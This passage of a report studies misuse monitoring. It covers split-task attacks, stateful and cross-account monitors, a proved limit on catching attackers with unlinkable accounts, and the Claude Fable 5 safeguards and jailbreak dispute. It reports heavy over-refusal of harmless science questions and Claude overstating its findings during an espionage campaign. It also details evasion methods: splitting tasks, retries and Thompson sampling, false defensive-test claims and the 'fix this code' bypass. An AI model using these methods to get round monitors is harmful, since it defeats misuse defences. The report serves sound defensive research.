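A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any part of it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol refused more split tasks than the older models, but refusals explain only part of their lower success rates. Opus 5 failed another 42.7% of split tasks because it made mistakes, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking. A more competent agent with the same safety training could therefore do more harm.

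The test may overstate the inherent limits of judging requests one at a time. Some of the small tasks refer to material in the company's files without describing its contents, which is closer to disguising the harm than to simply splitting it up. A monitor that also read the files might recognize the harm without knowing about the earlier requests.

Kothamasu and colleagues used only harmful tasks, so they did not measure false refusals. But a classifier strict enough to block these small tasks would probably also block a lot of routine office work.

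### Judging requests together

A *stateful monitor* is a safeguard that judges a request together with earlier ones. It can also refuse harmless requests, for instance when an honest user asks several questions that look suspicious together. A company can tolerate refusing only a small share of harmless requests, so *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the share of attacks caught at a chosen false-refusal rate as a key measure.

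Brown and colleagues compared a monitor that follows a single account with classifiers that judge one request at a time. The monitor searches up to 400 of a user's earlier requests, selects the 30 that seem most suspicious and uses a language model to judge them together. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

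Llama Guard, an ordinary safeguard classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 on the parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of each attack raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The comparison was demanding because the harmless cases were parts of biology questions that strong models readily answer. When Llama-3-70B classified a user's requests together instead of one at a time, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The extra history helped Llama Guard, a weaker model, much less, raising its AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79.

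Attackers could weaken the monitor by mixing in harmless requests. When one request in a hundred was harmful and the monitor was strict enough to catch 90% of attacks, 87% of its alarms were false, compared with 98.5% for the classifier that judged requests separately. These figures do not give a false-refusal rate, because they are shares of alarms, not of harmless users. Still, a company could hardly ban people based on alarms that are wrong this often.

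### Finding related requests across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who spread a task over several accounts. In its attack, a weaker model directed a stronger one, GPT-5.2, which received only requests that looked like ordinary engineering jobs. The weaker model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but solved 37–40% with GPT-5.2's help.

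Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request. Most requests never reach this last step, so the monitor causes almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues hid the attacks among harmless conversations and compared their monitor with one that used the same language model but read each conversation alone:

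| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85% | 4.30% |

The last four rows show the frontier moving outward. The stateful monitor caught more attacks at the same false-refusal rate, and it refused less than half as many harmless conversations when catching the same share of attacks. It also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Earlier detection matters because an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any part of it, even after the attacker has finished much of the work.

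The false-refusal rates are still high. A rate of 1.47% means refusing about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the total number of harmful ones (272). Anthropic's production classifiers refuse only 0.05% of requests, although that figure counts single requests rather than conversations and covers different dangers. In practice, harmful conversations are likely to be much rarer than one in a hundred, and the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew.

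The harmless traffic came mostly from coding agents and web assistants, and the monitor's rules prohibited hacking exercises like those security students do for practice. Brown and colleagues chose those rules to make a realistic test possible, not because they think companies should refuse such exercises. But the results can't show how often the monitor would refuse people like the student defenders in Campbell's study.

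Brown and colleagues also had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack successive versions of it for two months. The attackers could sometimes word related requests so differently that the monitor put them in separate groups. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to reduce both problems, but acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

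The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tried variants of the same prompt from different accounts. This supports AISI's view that a company should look for attackers trying many requests, not just for the one request that works.

### Monitoring without any accounts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the monitor receives a single stream of anonymous requests, with the parts of an attack scattered among other users' requests. Because these parts may look quite different from one another, Sun and colleagues trained a small model to recognize parts that serve the same harmful purpose. A second model, which did not receive this training, helps prevent the monitor from mistaking harmless users with a shared interest for a group of attackers.

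TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful purposes that had not appeared in its training data, with a false-refusal rate below 0.2%. When simulated attackers adapted to it, 18% of their attacks succeeded. Sun and colleagues used the same three AI models to split both harmful and harmless tasks, to stop the monitor from simply learning the style of split requests.

This result looks much better than those of Brown and colleagues, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Sun and colleagues removed harmless requests that an existing safeguard flagged as unsafe, which probably excluded many legitimate questions about dangerous subjects. The false-refusal rate for biologists or security professionals could therefore be well above 0.2%. The same method also split the harmful tasks used for training and testing, and a person might split them differently.

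### Which requests belong together

All three monitors recovered some of the separation that splitting had removed, because a series of requests can reveal a purpose that is hard to see in any one of them. This works only if harmless users rarely send the same combination. A security company that tests a client's network with permission may send the same series of requests as an intruder, and a monitor that reads the whole series still can't tell them apart without information about whether the client agreed.

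The monitor also needs access to the requests that belong together. The account-based monitor works only if they come from one account, while the other two need access to all the traffic and some detectable connection between the parts. In the attack tested by Jones and colleagues, an attacker can run the weak model on a private computer. The company that runs the strong model would then see the requests for secure programs, but not the step that added the flaws.

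*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that when stateful monitors succeeded in earlier tests, they could see all the requests whose answers the attacker combined. Attackers can keep a company from seeing that full history by splitting their requests across accounts the company cannot link.

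## Attackers using many accounts: a proved limit and its test

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, by the lead developer of TwinGate and four colleagues, proves a limit on how well even an ideal monitor can do against attackers whose accounts the service cannot link. The paper then tests ten policies on programming tasks. It measures false refusals among people who want the same help as the attacker, because such a monitor is most likely to refuse them.

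### What the service can see

The service sees the text of every request and can link some requests through accounts, timing and other technical details. It cannot see what happens to its answers after it sends them.

Suppose three accounts ask the detective-novel assistant about the wedding, the house and the village. The accounts may belong to three different readers, or to a single reader who will combine the answers. Everything the service sees can be identical in both cases, and a monitor must then treat them alike. It either refuses an innocent reader or lets the single reader identify the murderer.

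The same argument applies to anything the service computes from the requests, such as a draft answer, the model's internal activity or a classifier that keeps learning from traffic, because these would also be identical in both cases.

The researchers' ideal monitor has every advantage except that knowledge. It has unlimited computing power, has an exact record of which requests the service can link, and identifies without error what each request would provide. Any limit on this monitor also applies to real monitors that work from the same information.

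### The limit for one attempt

A harmful task in this study needs several pieces of help, which the researchers call operations. The attacker succeeds only by getting all of them, so a monitor can stop a task by refusing one. But harmless users ask for the same operations, and their requests are the matched harmless requests.

The proof assumes that the attacker's request for an operation could equally well be any of the requests for it, given everything the monitor can see. The researchers call this *role exchangeability*. If the monitor refuses the attacker with a probability of 30%, it must then refuse each harmless user who asks for that operation with a probability of 30% as well. For an attacker who makes one attempt at each operation, the best possible result is

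ASR = max{0, 1 − B/D}.

ASR is the attack success rate, here the chance that the attacker gets every operation of a task, for the task the monitor protects least well. B is the average number of matched harmless requests that the monitor refuses during an attack. D is the number of these requests it would have to refuse to stop every task. It is calculated by counting the harmless requests for the operation in each task that the fewest harmless users ask for, then adding up the counts for all tasks.

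Suppose ten other readers ask about the wedding, six about the house and four about the village. Refusing the question about the village protects this novel and frustrates only four readers, the fewest possible. If protecting a second novel means frustrating at least six harmless readers, D is 4 + 6 = 10. A company that tolerates one false refusal on average has a B of 1, so an attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

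No monitor can do better, because stopping the attacker with probability r causes at least 4r false refusals for one novel and 6r for the other, or 10r altogether. If only one false refusal is allowed, r can be at most 10%. The monitor can reach this limit by using a hidden random draw to decide when to refuse. For each novel, it picks the question whose refusal causes the fewest false refusals. It refuses both questions to everyone 10% of the time and answers everything the rest of the time.

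Using a single draw for both novels matters if the attacker only needs to learn the murderer in one of them. With separate draws, the monitor would protect both novels only 1% of the time, so the attacker would learn at least one murderer 99% of the time.

### The limit for repeated attempts

If people can try again after a refusal, the limit becomes

ASR = max{0, 1 − β/(d[R − (R − 1)β])}.

R is now the largest number of attempts that anyone makes at an operation, and β is the share of matched harmless requests, including retries, that the monitor refuses. The lower-case d is D written as a share of harmless users. It counts those who ask for the operations whose refusal affects the fewest harmless users, with one operation per task. When R is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − β/d, which is the earlier result in shares instead of numbers.

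If d is 0.0506, then 506 out of 10,000 harmless users ask for the operations that the monitor would refuse. If β is 1% and each user makes one attempt, the company can tolerate 100 refusals, so the monitor can refuse those operations 100/506 of the time, or 19.8%. Attacks succeed the other 80.2% of the time.

When sixteen attempts are allowed, each of the 506 users keeps trying, so a monitor that always refused these operations would cause 8,096 false refusals. To stay within its limit on false refusals, the monitor can refuse these operations only about 1.2% of the time, and attacks succeed 98.8% of the time.

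The general formula follows in the same way. If the monitor refuses the chosen operations with probability x, each harmless user receives R × d × x refusals on average. The number of requests per harmless user rises from 1 to 1 + (R − 1) × d × x, because each refused user sends R requests instead of one. Setting the ratio of refusals to requests equal to β and solving for x gives the fraction in the formula.

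The whole rise from 80.2% to 98.8% comes from assuming that harmless users retry as many times as attackers do. With sixteen attempts, only 0.063% of harmless users never get their answer, compared with 1% when everyone tries once. The researchers also give a version of the limit that counts these users instead of refused requests. If the company accepts that 1% of harmless users never get an answer, attacks succeed 80.2% of the time no matter how often people try. But with sixteen attempts each, those users would raise the share of refused requests to about 14%.

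Retries can also help attackers regardless of how the company counts refusals. The monitor in the proof makes one random draw and uses it for the whole attack. Suppose instead that each attempt has its own chance of getting through. If a task needs four operations and each attempt has a 50% chance, the attacker gets all four about 6% of the time with one attempt at each, but 88% of the time with five. The chance approaches 100% as attempts increase, unless there is at least one needed operation that the monitor always refuses, regardless of wording or account. If harmless requests for that operation look the same, legitimate users can never get it either.

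Attackers also get more information from refusals than the monitor does. They see which wording or account got through, but the monitor gets no feedback on whether it refused an attacker or a harmless user.

### Familiar and unfamiliar accounts

An attacker's new accounts stand out only if legitimate users have familiar ones. Suppose one regular customer sends all the harmless requests for an operation, while the attacker requests it from a new account. The monitor can serve the regular customer and refuse the new account. It makes a mistake only when the regular customer first appears.

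In the researchers' data, that is one false refusal for each of 91 tasks, or 0.80% of 11,393 matched harmless requests. If every harmless request also comes from a new account, an account's newness doesn't help distinguish attacks from harmless requests, and stopping every attack requires refusing 1,998 of the same 11,393 requests, or 17.54%.

The researchers also assigned harmless users to accounts at random in 800 ways that fell between these extremes. The median result matches the d of 0.0506 used above. With each of these costs in place of d and false refusals held at 1%, the formula gives:

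| Accounts of harmless users | False refusals needed to stop every one-attempt attack | Attack success, 1 attempt | Attack success, 2 attempts | Attack success, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.80% | 0% | 37.1% | 92.1% |
| Median random assignment | 5.06% | 80.2% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Always new | 17.54% | 94.3% | 97.1% | 99.6% |

Every row uses the same requests. In the one-attempt column, the share of attacks stopped ranges from all of them to about one in eighteen, depending on how legitimate users are spread over accounts. Results also varied a lot between the random assignments, 90% of which gave a one-attempt success rate between 36% and 91%.

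The first row describes attackers who use new accounts. Attackers who open accounts months in advance and use them for ordinary purposes might also look familiar.

### A test with matched harmless requests

The tests in Brown et al. and Sun et al. probably included few harmless users who wanted the same things as the attackers. A monitor can do well on such tests by refusing every request about a subject, because few of the harmless users ask about it.

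To close this gap, the researchers started from 491 invented programming tasks with an unauthorized purpose, which they ran only in a closed test environment. Two commercial models refused every task when asked directly. The attacker was an open-weight Qwen model with its refusals removed, and the researchers dropped any task it could complete alone. The attacker split each remaining task into two to six requests for pieces of code and sent them separately to the protected service. Of these tasks, 262 qualified because every piece passed automatic tests and the assembled program worked.

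AI models then rewrote the attacker's requests for harmless settings, varying the language, organization and style. The researchers kept a rewritten request only if its answer passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. Their main dataset contains the 91 tasks for which every operation had at least ten harmless matches, with 365 operations and 11,393 matched requests in total. They used a separate collection of 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from real ChatGPT conversations, to measure how often a monitor refuses people who want something unrelated.

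For each operation, different requests took the attacker's role in turn, while everything the monitor could see stayed the same. Without this rotation, a monitor could have seemed to detect attackers when it was only detecting how the researchers had built the dataset. All the matched harmless requests began with the same 162 characters, which the attacker's original requests lacked, so a simple classifier based on words and letter patterns could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly (AUC 0.9999). After the researchers removed the shared template, its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance.

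### Results for the ten policies

A policy could refuse at most 1% of matched harmless requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones. The researchers set each policy's threshold on one set of tasks and measured the results on others. The table gives the share of tasks for which the attacker got every operation with one attempt at each. It also includes an oracle, an imaginary monitor that knows who will combine the answers:

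| Policy | Attack success | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Word-based classifier | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Granite Guardian, a safeguard classifier | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% |
| AI judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| AI judge with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
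| AI judge with a neutral record of capabilities | 100% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Perfect recognition, with all users pooled | 0% | 22.34% |
| Oracle | 0% | 0% |

All the policies stayed within the 0.5% cap on ordinary requests. Of those that also met the 1% cap, only the judge with a running summary stopped any attacks, and it stopped just 2.4% of them. Three others exceeded the 1% cap and still let about 94% of attacks succeed.

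Thresholds also transferred poorly to 11 further task families that the defences had not encountered. The judge with a running summary stopped more than 97% of attacks there, but it refused 65% of the matched harmless requests. Even when the researchers chose new thresholds in hindsight, the lowest attack success rate within the 1% cap was 96.3%. Stopping every attack meant refusing 65.4% of matched harmless requests.

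Five of the monitors' eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the relevant capabilities from ordinary requests with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. The monitors were much worse at distinguishing the attacker's requests from matched harmless ones. The judge with a running summary refused 0.651% of the attacker's requests and 0.641% of the harmless ones.

The researchers gave the policy with perfect recognition an exact list of which operation each request would provide, so its results show what better reading of requests could achieve. When it pooled requests from all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22.34% of matched harmless requests, because unrelated people together had asked for all the parts of a task. Some of these refusals happened because the policy had to decide before later requests arrived. With hindsight, refusing about 17.6% would have been enough. When it kept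 a separate record for each account, it refused no harmless users, but attackers who used a new account for every request completed every task.

The oracle keeps a separate record for each person who combines answers, and it refuses only the request that would complete a harmful task. It therefore stops every attack and refuses no harmless requests.

### Retries and the number of harmless users

The researchers also checked that their test could detect a good defence. In one setting, when attackers had one attempt, their success rate was 8.75% against the word-based classifier and zero against the policy that matches requests to known operations. When attackers could reword the request and retry once, both rates rose to almost 99%.

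Simulated attackers also learned quickly. Across 3,072 simulated cases, an attacker who always used the same approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. Another attacker reached 99.4% using Thompson sampling, a standard trial-and-error method for finding the option that works best. It learned only from whether the service had answered or refused.

Attacks also succeeded more often when more harmless users wanted the same operations. When matched harmless requests outnumbered initial attack requests by more than eleven to one, at least 99.4% of attacks succeeded after one attempt against every policy that met the caps, and all succeeded after two. When the numbers were equal, attack success with two of the AI judges was 39.8% and 65.0% after one attempt, and 84.2% and 100% after five.

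### How far the result reaches

The results for practical monitors are weaker evidence than the result for the policy with perfect recognition, which made no reading mistakes. Four of the monitors used a small AI judge that read at most 400 characters of each request. For nearly all the matched harmless requests, those characters contained only the background material before the request itself. TwinGate, as released, reads only the first 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of a request, while the requests in this test typically ran to more than a thousand. It still stopped no attacks within the caps after the researchers fixed this. Larger models that read whole requests might do better than any monitor in the table.

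Rotating the roles makes the attacker's requests interchangeable with harmless ones. The experiment therefore shows what follows if they are interchangeable, but not whether real attackers can make them so. A real attacker's requests might differ in timing, coding style or order of arrival, and a monitor that detected such differences could beat the formula. But differences don't always help the monitor, since three classifiers rated requests written by the attacker's own model as less suspicious than otherwise equivalent requests from the service's model.

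The choice of tasks also favoured attackers. Only 53% of the 491 tasks worked when split, even with no defence. From these, the researchers kept the ones whose parts were easy to ask for in a harmless setting. A 100% success rate therefore covers only tasks that the attacker could already complete by splitting them. All the tasks involved programming, where automatic tests can check each piece. Splitting a task in a biology laboratory could be harder, because someone has to carry out the steps and notice when one has gone wrong.

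The harmless requests came from AI models, so they cannot show how many real people want these operations. The researchers measure false refusals among matched requests because a low rate across all harmless requests can hide a high rate among the matched ones. In one simulated mix of traffic, matched requests made up only 0.061% of all harmless requests. The policy with perfect recognition could stop every attack there while refusing about 0.016% of all harmless requests, but it would refuse a quarter of the people who wanted those operations.

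### What real traffic shows

The largest gap is the lack of public data on how legitimate users who want these capabilities are spread over accounts. The closest evidence concerns a different problem, model extraction, in which competitors collect a model's answers through many accounts and use them to train their own model. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, inserted simulated extraction campaigns into real ChatGPT conversations, treating each internet address as an account.

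Khilar's monitors looked for groups of accounts whose requests were unusually similar in subject. They caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. But ordinary users also form such groups, for example when many students have the same homework. A monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive ordinary group. One measure of how much ordinary users' requests changed together roughly doubled between two periods in the same collection of conversations, so a company cannot assume that the grouping it measured last year still holds.

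Khilar also proves a limit much like the one for split tasks. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like a campaign appears in half of all weeks, a monitor that may raise false alarms in at most 1% of weeks can catch at most 2% of campaigns.

Imitation reduced what these simulated attackers gained. Campaigns that escaped every monitor improved the competitor's model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. Attackers who split a harmful task may lose less by imitating. In the main tests, Khilar's campaigns made up 14–50% of the accounts under observation. When the attackers' share was 2.5% or less, no monitor both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low.

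Real attackers sometimes fail to keep their accounts separate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced the accounts that Anthropic banned. Anthropic still traced the campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and other clues, including shared payment methods in one case.

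But Anthropic can report only the campaigns it found, and those were very large. A task in the programming test needs about four answers, so it leaves far fewer traces than those campaigns did.

### Information and costs that escape the limit

The limit applies when a service relies only on requests and imperfect links between accounts, and attackers can open new accounts freely. A service can escape the limit by learning more about who is asking. The researchers suggest using payment records, reputation and credentials that confirm something about a user without revealing the user's identity. Programmes that verify professionals also provide such information.

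Even partial links between accounts can help a lot. Given 30% of the accounts in a campaign, Khilar's monitor could find 96–100% of all the campaign's accounts from their requests. The test favored the monitor, which was also given the number of accounts to look for and had its thresholds set on the same data.

A service can also make new accounts more expensive. Many online platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports that getting around this check cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. An attacker who made sixteen attempts at each of four operations, with a new account every time, would need 64 accounts, which would cost about $17 at the American price and $316 at the Japanese one.

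Those prices are averages across online platforms, and AI companies may check new customers more carefully. A phone check at these prices would barely slow down an attacker who wanted to complete one valuable task. Stricter checks would cost attackers more, but they would also put off legitimate new customers.

Another option is to slow down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and check whether their work moves to other accounts. In Khilar's simulation, this caught every campaign that moved its work. It also flagged harmless teams with backup accounts 82–98% of the time, slowed down legitimate users in the suspicious groups and took twelve weeks.

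Finally, a company can limit what people do with the answers. If a model runs code only inside a closed environment, or only on systems that the user has permission to test, an attacker who collects every piece of a harmful program may still be unable to use it there. This does not help if the attacker can copy the pieces and run them on another computer.

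## Deployed systems: disguised attackers and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Real attackers have both used false identities and split up their tasks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

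The hackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, so Claude worked on them without seeing the wider purpose. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly to approve important decisions.

False claims like these give models a reason to distrust users who say they are authorized, as the student defenders in Campbell's study did.

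Anthropic eventually noticed the attack because it was sustained. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than people work. Anthropic then banned the accounts as it found them and improved its classifiers for cyberattacks. A slower campaign spread over more accounts would have been harder to notice.

Even with the disguise, Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or reported login details that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

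### The safety margin at launch

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building advanced AI models. When a classifier detected one of these subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told.

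The cybersecurity classifiers blocked clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as requests to find vulnerabilities. As a safety margin, they also blocked some requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin helps against disguises as well as ordinary mistakes. Suppose that seriously harmful requests have a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10, and that a disguise can lower the score by 3 points. With a threshold of 7, a request disguised to score 5 instead of 8 gets through. With a threshold of 4, the system still blocks it, and the disguise helps only with requests that originally scored 7 or less, which are less dangerous. However, the lower threshold also blocks harmless users' requests that score between 4 and 7.

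Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". It wanted to release the model quickly and improve the classifiers afterwards. In biology and chemistry, it sent most requests to Opus 4.8 and did not try to distinguish finely between harmful and harmless ones. It later said that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

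### Who the safeguards affected

In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes people who never ask about science or security and any attackers whom the classifiers correctly stopped.

Independent testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several of their results, which the table compares with Anthropic's figure:

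| What the testers measured | Share that Fable 5 refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| All sessions, in Anthropic's early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

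Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, also published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 declined and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 filling in and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same set of answers, Fable 5 declined at least 37.6% of the questions. Since these are exam questions, practically all of those were refusals of harmless questions.

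On Vals AI's overall index, the difference was 0.22 percentage points (75.14% versus 74.92%). The safeguards hardly affected most work but removed Fable 5 almost entirely from some subjects.

Neither GPQA score describes every user's experience. When a request was blocked, people using Anthropic's own apps automatically got an answer from Opus 4.8, so the 55.56% figure exaggerates what they lost. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they had enabled the switch to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 also does well on GPQA, so users who got its answers lost little on that test, but a researcher could lose more on a harder problem that only Fable 5 can solve.

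None of this appeared in Anthropic's general test of false refusals. With its classifiers active on claude.ai, Fable 5 declined 0.49% of the harmless prompts, the same share as Opus 4.8. Most of those prompts probably didn't concern the blocked subjects, and an answer from Opus 4.8 may not have counted as a refusal.

On launch day, security professionals joked about the restrictions, according to an open letter that many of them later signed. Within three days, Anthropic said many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, called the safeguards "overeager" and not especially precise.

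### Attacks on the launch version

Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than Anthropic's earlier public models. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI attacker tried to get each model to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could send up to 400 messages, split a task into smaller parts, and go back or start again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

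Opus 4.8 also had safeguards, but they were less strict, so the fall from 57% to 5% is roughly what Anthropic gained in exchange for the extra false refusals. Better classifiers may account for part of the gain, and Anthropic did not test Fable 5 with a narrower margin.

People also attacked the safeguards in a public competition with rewards, making about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 fitted with nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task, and no universal one. They could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, which made the test easier for the defence.

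AISI had more success. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got answers to individual questions about hacking. About two days later, it sometimes worked for several steps of a longer task, but not reliably for a whole task. AISI warned against using these times to measure the strength of the safeguards, because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

Another outside tester tried 30 fixed disguises, all publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. Adaptive attackers, however, had begun to get past the same safeguards within hours.

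### Amazon's report and the export controls

Soon after the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

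Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

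Anthropic's account sounds slightly more serious. Anthropic confirms that Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and adds that the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may describe the same output, since a good way to test a repair is to try the attack it should prevent.

### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons for the controls. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other officials focused on the jailbreak.

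In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an unnamed official says that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos alarmed the administration, and that the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The need for that time would be a reason to restrict a very capable model for a few weeks, even if its safeguards were unusually good.

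David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that the jailbreak broke the barrier between the consumer model and the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but Sacks thought any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious.

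In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

Semafor also reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, Fable 5's classifiers could not have removed that concern, because they do not control who can use Mythos.

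In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said no other department had conducted a review and that the law did not require one. The government and Anthropic were already in conflict over military uses of AI, though Sacks denied that this had influenced the decision.

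### Jailbreak or ordinary defensive work

Moussouris did not consider Amazon's method a bypass. Defenders need to ask an AI model to repair code, explain why the repair matters and test that it works. She argued that Anthropic could not meaningfully stop the behaviour and that trying to would make the model worse for defence. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

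Other security professionals agreed that the controls were a mistake. More than 80 had signed an open letter against them by June 14, and Techzine later counted more than a hundred. The letter is good evidence of what defenders need but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

Attackers can still use the request. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repair to learn where the vulnerability is. This makes "fix this code" a dual-use request. Programmers send it all the time, and an attacker with a copy of somebody else's code can send the same words.

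The disagreement is mainly about how much an attacker gains. Administration officials said the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the underlying model. Anthropic said it exposed none of the abilities that set that model apart, such as combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. The company called it a borderline case for the safeguards, saying the workaround had got past the classifiers but reached only the safety margin, where requests are unlikely to be dangerous.

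To support this, Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers used known or planted vulnerabilities. On more difficult code, the same request might lead Fable 5 to a vulnerability that the weaker models would miss. To find out, someone would have to test the technique on code with vulnerabilities that only Fable 5's underlying model can find.

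After the dispute, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique was easy to find, especially after it was in the news. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much it added to existing tools and how many kinds of attack it helped with.

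### The new classifier

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with an additional classifier. The classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

If Moussouris meant that Anthropic could not block the behaviour, she was wrong, but she was at least partly right in predicting that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the classifier flagged, so the increase could have been barely noticeable or a serious nuisance for programmers.

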